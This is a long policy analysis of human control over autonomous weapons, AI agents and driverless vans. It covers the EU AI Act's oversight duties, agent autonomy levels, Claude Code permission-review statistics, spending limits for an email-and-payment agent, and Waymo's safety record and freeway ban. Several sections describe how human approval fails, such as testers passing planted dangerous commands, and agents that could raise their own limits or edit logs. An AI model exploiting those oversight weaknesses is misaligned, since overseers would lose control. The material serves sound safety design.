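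The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. It has long argued that the law of war already applies to these weapons and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. In a 2018 paper for the UN group, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, American officials argued that automated targeting could reduce harm to civilians. That may well be true of some weapons, and it is a reason to oppose a general ban. But it doesn't justify refusing a binding duty to limit how long and where a weapon operates, which the Pentagon's own directive already comes close to requiring.

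Russia has also resisted binding rules and has argued for years that existing humanitarian law is enough. In December 2023, it voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4. Turkey was among the 11 states that abstained.

If treaty supporters insist on consensus, Russia or the United States can weaken the text, and useful measures can disappear, as the limit on targets did. If they negotiate elsewhere, they can write a stronger treaty, but it won't bind the states that stay out. For safety, the details of the duties may matter more than whether they are legally binding. A binding duty to exercise "context-appropriate" judgment could change less on the battlefield than a voluntary standard that requires commanders to set and record an expiry time for every mission.

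### When a supplier sets the limits

Companies, as well as governments, try to limit military AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances from the Pentagon that nobody would use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the disagreement over contract terms became public in February 2026. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes as blacklisting.

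The presidential memorandum of 5 June turned the government's position into a general rule. It orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). According to The Next Web, it also bars a supplier from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns.

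The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's October article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The majority accepted the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

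A contractual limit is a form of indirect control, since the supplier and the customer agree on it before anyone uses the system. The supplier may know better than the military where a model fails, and it can set limits years before a treaty takes effect. But a contract binds only the two parties. A customer that dislikes the terms can buy from a competitor, and the public may never learn what either contract permitted. The Pentagon also has a fair objection to letting a private company decide which lawful military operations may go ahead, because voters can't remove the company's managers.

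A supplier's power to withdraw a model is harder to defend than its power to refuse a sale. If a supplier could switch off software while a ship was using it against incoming missiles, the crew might die, and the supplier would be outside the chain of command that the UN draft calls for. It makes sense for the military to hold that power.

It makes much less sense to end contracts with every company that asks for limits. Some limits express a company's values, but others may reflect what its tests found, and if a customer punishes both, companies will tell it less about both. Aircraft makers tell air forces how fast and how high a plane can safely fly, and air forces don't regard this as interference with command. The Pentagon could require AI suppliers to disclose the tasks for which they consider a model unreliable, and require a named official to sign whenever the military uses it for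 one of them. The government would still decide whether to use the model, but it would have to do so with knowledge of the supplier's concerns.

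## Writing the duties for decision software and AI agents

When a program wrongly refuses a benefit or pays a false invoice, the mistake is less obvious than a van braking too late. There may be weeks to correct it, but someone has to notice it first. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 covers the oversight that the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must make possible. Article 26 covers the duties of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

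### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including when a system is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a system needs, even though the AI Act uses the system's purpose to decide whether it is high-risk.

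The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. In each case, the overseer must be able to do five things. Suppose a European benefits agency uses a machine-learning program to flag people for fraud, as Michigan's MIDAS program did.

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for a caseworker at the agency |
|---|---|
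| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knows that the program often misreads people with two part-time jobs, and can see when the number of flags jumps |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Knows that reviewers tend to accept flags, and can see how many flags later proved wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Can see which records led to a flag, and knows that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of fraud |
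| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Can drop an accusation |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Can suspend new fraud findings while benefits continue |

The provider needs to consider what else the stop button halts. If it also froze every benefit payment, caseworkers would be right to hesitate before using it. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so a system may act by itself while someone monitors it.

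The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed one false match in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one false match in 25. But two people looking at the same blurred image next to the same suggested name will often make the same mistake. The second person should at least not see the first one's answer.

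EU or national law can drop the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. In these uses, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

### What the deployer must add, and when

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the benefits agency, the caseworker must have the authority to drop an accusation as well as a button for doing so. "Support" should include time. A caseworker who receives 200 flags a day has little time to review each one, but the Act sets no limit on caseloads.

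*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this division of work, with the Act's focus on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider that sells the same program to 50 agencies can warn all of them about the bias, but it can't control their caseloads or stop a manager from asking why one caseworker rejects so many flags.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley says the regulation entered into force on 27 July. According to the trade body Leaseurope, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The fraud program would be a stand-alone system, so an agency that starts using it in December 2026 has about a year before the December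 2027 date.

### Does the Act require proof that oversight works?

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness or what level is enough. A provider might try to comply with a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, without testing whether users catch mistakes. The duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to enforce, as *Automation bias in the AI Act* also points out. An inspector can check that the warning exists, but not whether a caseworker still has it in mind when using the system.

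Proof matters even more when the errors overseers have to catch are rare, because people miss rare errors most often, as in the visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. If these requirements work, the errors left for overseers to catch will be rare.

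Defenders of the Act can reply that a law for every high-risk system must be general, and that technical standards will supply the detail. That is a serious reply, because a system that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed the duties partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines first. Work on the standards continues, and Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14. The guideline can help companies comply but can't add to their legal duties.

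The criticism therefore holds for the Act as written, and the standards will address it only if they require results as well as documents. A useful standard would make the provider test people similar to the system's future overseers with planted errors, as in the city's test of its van supervisors, and report the results. The deployer would then repeat the test with its own staff and normal caseload.

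Small deployers would find this difficult. A benefits office would have to process 5,900 cases, with one planted error per hundred, to collect the 59 planted errors that the city's test requires. Small offices that use the same program could pool their results, provided their caseloads and screens are similar.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

Article 14 works best for a program that produces one output at a time for a person to judge. An AI agent uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. It might read a mailbox, open a web page, run some code and pay a bill, and each step can look harmless even if together they do damage. General office work is also not normally on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

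Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its design lets it operate without the user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role and illustrate them with an agent writing a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | The user's role | Who plans the report | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
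| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct the work, and call on the agent for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comment, request changes and pause the agent, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supply passwords, resolve problems and approve the types of action chosen beforehand |
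| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the log and switch the agent off |

The agent has the same model and tools at every level, so a regulator can require more human involvement without requiring a less capable agent. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

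But a regulator needs to know what an agent can do as well as what role its user plays. An agent at level 2 with access to the payroll can do far more harm than one at level 5 that runs thousands of calculations unsupervised but has only a calculator. The levels can also exaggerate differences in risk. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs one click of approval to earn money is about as risky as one that needs none.

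They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given setting. A new tool would require a new certificate. To find the level, testers would first run the agent without help, then gradually increase the user's involvement until the agent succeeded often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, not how much control it offers. An agent that can finish the task alone would be rated level 5 even if it lets its user take over at any moment. The certifier should therefore also check that the user can pause, correct and stop the agent.

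### How people supervise agents

Users move between these roles as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

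Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions don't measure how many dangerous actions people catch. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

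The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. These questions are useful, but like the signals to Germany's technical supervisor, they alert the user only to problems the machine has detected.

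Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by its customers' agents. An AI model classified 73% of them as having some form of human involvement, probably an overestimate because the model sometimes misclassified actions that had none. The share was 87% for actions on the simplest tasks and 67% for those on complex ones.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If that share held for a particular agent, a rule requiring approval for irreversible actions would interrupt it once every 125 actions, which people could tolerate. But the share won't hold for every agent. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where people can test work before they release it. An agent that sends emails all day, by contrast, does something irreversible every few minutes.

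### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* against building agents at the top of the scale. They rank agents by how much control the AI model has over what the program does. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. Higher up, it chooses which tools to use and when to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. They examine how higher levels affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and conclude that people face more risks as they give up more control.

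Mitchell and colleagues argue, in part, that errors accumulate, so a wrong figure in step two can spoil everything up to step twenty. Steps that are safe one at a time can also combine into something harmful. At the top level of autonomy, unlike the lower ones, developers can't list in advance what the agent might run. At lower levels they decide which code is available, so they can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a route they didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues consider the foreseeable harms of full autonomy many and its benefits unclear, and they think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance.

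Their definition leaves some doubt about what they would forbid. They describe fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". Claude Code writes and runs code, but within limits that users and administrators can set. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The proposal makes most sense as a ban on agents that can remove their own limits, since a ban on all agents that write and run code would cover tools that millions of people could use safely.

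Supporters of full autonomy have argued that it would help us understand human intelligence, or that powerful AI could make up for human error. A stronger, more recent argument is that the human control Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve may protect people less than an automatic check does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent for programming. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

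Human review added almost nothing to the automatic check. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake had no consequences for them. The comparison also omits how often the automatic check blocks harmless commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

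Evidence from ordinary use is similar. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but people evidently read plans and approve individual commands without reading them carefully. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most subscribers, so the February figures describe people who had chosen to give up manual approval, and many users since then will never have had it.

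This evidence refutes the idea that a person should approve every action, but it is compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' weaker demand that people keep some control. An automatic check is a form of indirect control if people set its rules and the agent can't change them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Mitchell and colleagues' historical example is a false warning in 1980 of more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, which people could check against other warning systems. It supports human approval for grave decisions that people can check in this way, but has little bearing on routine steps.

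Feng and colleagues would allow an observer-only agent where someone has shown that human intervention makes the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world. Both exceptions are reasonable if the developer has to prove that they apply.

### Official guidance in 2026

In a February study, Anthropic advised lawmakers not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an obvious interest in that advice, but two governments that issued guidance on agents in May 2026 did not require such approval either.

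The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, draws on the scheme by Feng and colleagues but reduces it to four levels. A person approves every action, works alongside the agent, approves only critical steps, or just observes. The framework separately treats the agent's *action-space*, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do. It is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law.

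IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and suggests letting users add others, such as purchases above a certain amount. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action. Organisations should also track how often and how quickly people override the agent. A low override rate may mean that people are rubber-stamping its actions or that the agent is performing well. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests, and either explanation could account for that figure. Organisations can distinguish between them by planting errors and checking whether people catch them.

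In one of the framework's case studies, the software firm Dayos scored its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, with regular audits afterwards. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair, and it does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The method is sound, but classing password resets as fully reversible is doubtful. If the agent gives an impostor access to an account, a second reset won't recover any data the impostor has already copied.

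Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported that three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users must keep the final say over what the agent does by itself. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to determine where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and recalls, while oversight of office and entertainment agents relies mostly on self-assessment.

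The guidelines don't specify which decisions belong in which of the three groups, so companies have little to comply with yet. But they classify decisions instead of whole agents, which is the better starting point for a law because one agent usually makes decisions of all three kinds.

### An agent with email and a payment account

Suppose the company that runs the city's delivery vans gives an agent access to its office mailbox and a payment account. The agent answers customers, refunds lost parcels and pays suppliers, taking about 400 actions a day. An employee who spent 15 seconds approving each action would need 100 minutes a day, and if the employee behaved like Anthropic's testers, most of those approvals would be worth very little.

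The company can instead match the control to the action.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting mail, drafting replies, moving messages to the bin | Yes | A log and an undo button |
| Sending a routine reply to a customer who has written in | No, but a mistake usually does little harm | A limit of 30 replies an hour, with staff reading a sample |
| Refunding a lost parcel | Rarely | A limit of $50 per refund and $300 in any 24 hours |
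| Paying a known supplier for an invoice that matches an order | Sometimes, if the supplier cooperates | A limit of $500 per invoice and $1,000 in any 24 hours, with approval above either |
| Paying a new supplier, or an old one whose bank details have changed | Often not | Approval, after a call to a number the company already had |
| Accepting a contract, or sending files to a new address | No | Approval |
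| Deleting messages permanently | No | Blocked |
| Raising its own limits or editing the log | Not reliably | Blocked; only a person can do it, from a separate account |

Sending routine replies without approval departs from IMDA's guidance, which gives sending communications as an example of an irreversible action that may need approval. If staff had to approve 150 replies a day about late parcels, they would soon stop reading them, and might then approve an important request without reading it. The hourly limit stops a fault from quickly sending the same wrong reply to every customer, though it doesn't prevent individual wrong replies.

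A limit on each payment is not enough without a limit on the total. An agent that made a $50 refund every ten seconds would spend $18,000 in an hour without breaking the limit per refund. With limits on the total, the company can calculate the most that the agent could lose without anyone's approval:

maximum loss = limit per 24 hours × days between checks of the log

The two 24-hour limits add up to $1,300. If staff check the log every weekday afternoon, the longest gap is the three days from Friday to Monday, so the maximum loss is $3,900. A company that can't afford that can lower the limits or suspend payments at weekends.

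The payment service has to enforce these limits itself, because an agent told not to spend more than $300 may misread the instruction or lose track of it. IMDA likewise prefers fixed technical limits to written instructions, and describes how the company Terminal 3 applies them to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above it.

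Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. The mail service could hold each reply for ten minutes, and the payment service could hold supplier payments until the next morning. An employee who notices a mistake in that time can stop the reply or payment before it goes out. Customers and suppliers will hardly notice the wait.

If the limits leave about six requests a day for approval, an employee can spend two minutes on each, or 12 minutes a day. The screen should show the payee, the amount, the original invoice and anything that has changed since the last payment, such as a new account number. If nobody answers, the payment waits. The worst result is normally a late fee, so waiting is a safe fallback here, unlike for a missile or a van on a railway crossing.

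The employee also needs a stop button. Closing the agent's window may leave payments in the queue, so the button should revoke the agent's access to the mailbox and the account and freeze any payment that hasn't gone out. Once a month, the manager could add a false invoice with altered bank details to test whether the employee catches it. The payment service should block that transfer even if the employee approves it.

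On Feng and colleagues' scale, the employee is an observer while the agent sorts mail and an approver before it pays a new supplier. A certificate that gave this agent a single level would misdescribe much of its work. A law on such agents would do better to attach duties to types of action, and it could divide those duties between provider and deployer, as the AI Act does. The provider would have to supply limits that the agent can't change, a complete log and a working stop button. The deployer would have to set the limits, name the people who approve payments and check the log, and give them time to do it.

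## Deciding when human control may be reduced, and when it must be restored

After a few good months, the van company might let its office agent pay larger bills without approval. A regulator can treat human control over vehicles the same way, reducing it when evidence shows that a person adds little and restoring it when the evidence changes. This requires permits with several steps, a standard of proof for each step, and rules for returning to an earlier step.

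### Permits in steps

California issues permits of this kind. A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, and then without one, before it may apply for a deployment permit, which lets it offer a commercial service. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Carrying parcels for a fee counts as deployment, so driverless delivery vans would have to go through all the steps. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to widen a light vehicle's operating domain usually needs another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case.

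Waymo has moved through these steps over several years. In October 2018 it received the state's first permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel, on condition that someone monitored them at all times, as Streetsblog California's *Driverless Cars Are Coming to Silicon Valley* (2018) reported. It received a deployment permit in September 2021, and in November 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) expanded the area where its driverless cars could operate. A company that carries passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

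California's last step still involves people. A deployed driverless car must have a communication link for remote help, and the company must continuously monitor the state of both. A regulator could add a further step with no routine remote staff, as Florida's law already allows.

Each step should change only one thing. If a company removes the safety driver and starts driving at night in the same month, nobody will know which change caused a rise in crashes.

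### What the safety case has to show

California requires a safety case to cover five areas. Functional safety concerns what happens when a part such as a camera or brake fails. Safety of the intended function concerns harm that occurs when nothing has failed, for example because a working camera can't distinguish a closed lane from an open one. The company must also address the safety of its AI, its defences against hackers, and its daily operations. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the case.

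An application to reduce human control should also list every task the person has been doing. A safety driver brakes for hazards the car misses, but may also notice a strange noise, wave a fire engine past or help an injured cyclist. For each task, the company should show that the machine or another person now does it, or that it no longer needs to be done.

The company then has to compare how the vehicle performs with and without the supervisor. Comparing the vehicle with ordinary drivers helps a regulator decide whether to allow it at all, but only the company's record of interventions can show what the supervisor contributes.

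### How many miles are enough

Suppose that serious events happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. If a fleet drives n miles without one, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below r once a fleet with rate r would have had no more than a 5% chance of doing so:

P(no events in n miles) = e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

For a rate of one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average, n is 300 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would be unlikely to pass this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none. If there is one death, the distance needed rises to 474 million miles.

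Injury crashes provide enough evidence sooner because they are far more common. The first two rows of the table use crash rates for human drivers in the American cities where Waymo operates. The table assumes each of the city's 20 vans drives 100 miles a day.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no event | Miles needed with one event | Time for 20 vans with no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
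| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.3 million | 13 months |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 23 million | 20 years |
| Death | 0.01 | 300 million | 474 million | 411 years |

The 50,000 miles that California requires at each phase are far too few to show that a light autonomous vehicle is safer than a human driver. At the injury rate in the table, an average driver would have an 83% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The requirement can expose obvious faults, but most of the proof has to come from the safety case.

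The formula also does not account for changes to the vehicle. If a company installs new software every month, most of its miles come from versions it no longer uses. It can count those miles only if it shows that the new version drives at least as well in the same situations, for instance by replaying recorded hazards in simulation.

### A fair comparison

A comparison between autonomous cars and human drivers has to use the same kinds of road and the same conditions. According to Waymo, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. An autonomous car with a rate of four would be safer than the average driver in San Francisco but would have about twice the injury crash rate of the average driver in Phoenix.

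Both sides of the comparison also have to define a crash the same way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied 736 crashes that driverless-car companies reported between 2021 and 2024. For most of that period, companies had to report even a scrape on the way into a car park, which few drivers would report to the police. Researchers read the crash descriptions and judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of the crashes (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

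This correction can reverse the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. If the 22% share also applied to Waymo's cars, counting minor crashes too would have raised their rate to about 5.8 and made them look more dangerous than human drivers.

A subtler mistake is to compare a count of crashed vehicles with a count of crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. A driverless fleet's crashes per mile are effectively a count of crashed vehicles per mile, because nearly every crash involves just one of the fleet's cars. Comparing that rate with human crashes per mile would make an equally safe fleet look 1.8 times as dangerous.

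### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In the company's own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

Waymo counted all the crashes it had reported to the federal regulator, regardless of fault. It calculated the human crash rate from police and mileage records for the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and these were also 82% less frequent.

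IIHS reached a similar result from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. This is good support from outside Waymo, though IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because companies aren't required to report it. In San Francisco, the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35%. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that differences in what people report to the police may explain the smaller reduction.

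The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell just as much. This suggests that empty trips explain little of the difference.

The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than the average driver. It is not yet proven that they also kill fewer, because Waymo itself considers its mileage too low to compare deaths separately. The average driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. British law aims for the higher standard of a careful and competent driver. And Waymo's cars drove these miles with remote assistants available, so we can't conclude from the record that the assistants are unnecessary.

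### Back from the freeway

In May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction, and the company paused its freeway rides. A federal recall report in June described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo updated its software to handle closures better, and its cars began returning to the freeways at the end of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

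Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the first incident, and called the episodes "largely isolated".

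The DMV disagreed, and on 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, as KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. As of 18 November the ban was still in force, and the DMV had given no date for lifting it. Before the ban can be lifted, Waymo has to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

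The DMV's freeway ban applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), and the company continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Its driverless cars still carry passengers on city streets. The DMV therefore sent Waymo back to the first step of the permit system, but only for freeways.

Waymo's safety record could not show whether the ban was justified, because the comparison leaves out freeways. Even a comparison that included them would have left out the incident at the Highway 101 closure, since no crash occurred. To judge whether the incidents were isolated, the DMV would need to know how many closures the cars had handled correctly. But it didn't have to wait for that number before acting, because a similar failure had recurred about three months after the cars returned with new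 software, and the next one might have killed a construction worker.

### Can keeping a person cost lives?

If a machine is safer than a human driver, delaying its introduction also leads to injuries. At the rates in Waymo's analysis, average human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles on city streets than Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo also cites a study by RAND, a research organisation, which modelled different dates for introducing driverless cars. In the model, introducing them when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for them to become much safer.

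Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" how many people human drivers kill. He would judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by one viral video.

This is a strong argument against demanding perfection and against making people drive where the machine drives better. It is a weaker argument against supervision, because a supervisor doesn't replace the machine. Supervision increases deaths only if supervisors often step in wrongly, or if their wages make the service so expensive that people drive themselves instead. The argument also needs evidence from the conditions in question, because a car that is safer than a human driver in town may not be safer on a freeway.

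The opposing argument is that a good average can hide rare failures. A fault that causes a disaster once in 300 million miles, on average, has a 40% chance of not appearing in 271 million. Driverless cars also share software, so they share its faults. The formula for the miles assumes independent events, so it underestimates how much driving is needed to reveal a shared fault. For example, a fault that appears only in snow would never be found by driving in cities without snow.

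That is a good reason to expect surprises, but people don't necessarily handle them. The safety driver in Tempe didn't look up until about a second before the crash. A driver who sees cones across a freeway lane has an easier task than the Tempe driver did, and usually more time, so putting specialists at the wheel is a sensible precaution there. A remote assistant might not have helped if the cars never sent a request to check whether the road was closed.

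Both arguments can be right about the same fleet because they concern different tasks. A regulator can stop requiring someone to watch ordinary driving and still require someone who can halt every vehicle when the same fault appears twice. Halting a fleet of any size takes only one person on duty, so this safeguard should remain even at the last step.

### Rules for going back

If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, California's rules let it immediately reduce the number of vehicles, their hours or their operating domain, or require a test driver or support staff on board. It can also suspend the permit immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information, or for vehicles with an open recall of their automated driving system. For less urgent problems, the company gets 30 days' notice.

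A company that objects to an immediate restriction can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. This is right, because losing three weeks of business to an unnecessary restriction is less serious than a death that could result from delaying a necessary one.

The rules are vaguer about how a restriction ends. The company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once the department is satisfied. The rules don't say what evidence is enough, so a company can't plan its tests and the public can't judge the decision. The regulator could set a standard by applying the formula for the miles to encounters with the hazard. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a car mishandles fewer than one closure in 100, the car would have to handle 299 varied closures in a row without a failure.

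A restriction adds a safeguard, so it should last until the company proves that the problem is gone. The Pentagon's waivers should expire automatically because they remove a safeguard. To keep a restriction from lasting out of habit, the regulator can review it every month and publish its reasons for continuing it.

After a failure, the regulator should restore human control only where tests have shown that a person can help, and should otherwise restrict the vehicles.

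### Steps and triggers for the vans

Staff at the remote centre must currently approve every plan a van makes for getting round an obstacle. The vans make about 320 requests in a 16-hour day. Suppose the city would drop this requirement if fewer than one plan in 10,000 was dangerous. By the same formula, reviewers would have to check 30,000 plans and find none dangerous. The vans would take 94 days to produce that many if every request came with a plan. The reviewers should judge the plans without knowing what the staff decided.

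The city could then let ten vans drive around stationary obstacles by themselves, at no more than 10 km/h, and keep requiring human approval for the other ten. It could compare hard braking, blocked traffic and complaints between the two groups, since injuries would be too rare to compare. The vans should still ask for help near school buses and emergency crews, where a mistake could be fatal and there are too few examples to prove much.

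Some events should reverse these steps without a debate about what they mean.

| Trigger | Immediate limit | Who imposes it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van enters a closed street | No van drives on a street with roadworks | The company's duty manager, within ten minutes | 299 varied closures in a row, with a safety driver who never has to step in |
| The same dangerous fault appears in two vans within a day | All vans make a safe stop | The duty manager | A corrected or earlier software version, after a trial on two vans |
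| A van makes a dangerous plan without approval | Approval returns for all 20 vans | The city | Another 30,000 plans without a dangerous one |
| Two injury crashes within 12 months | A speed cap of 30 km/h and a review | The city | A finding that the vans did not cause the crashes, or a tested remedy |
| Supervisors fail a surprise drill | Fewer vans on the road | The city | A repeated test that they pass |
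| The company conceals or falsifies a report | Suspension | The city | An outside audit of its records |

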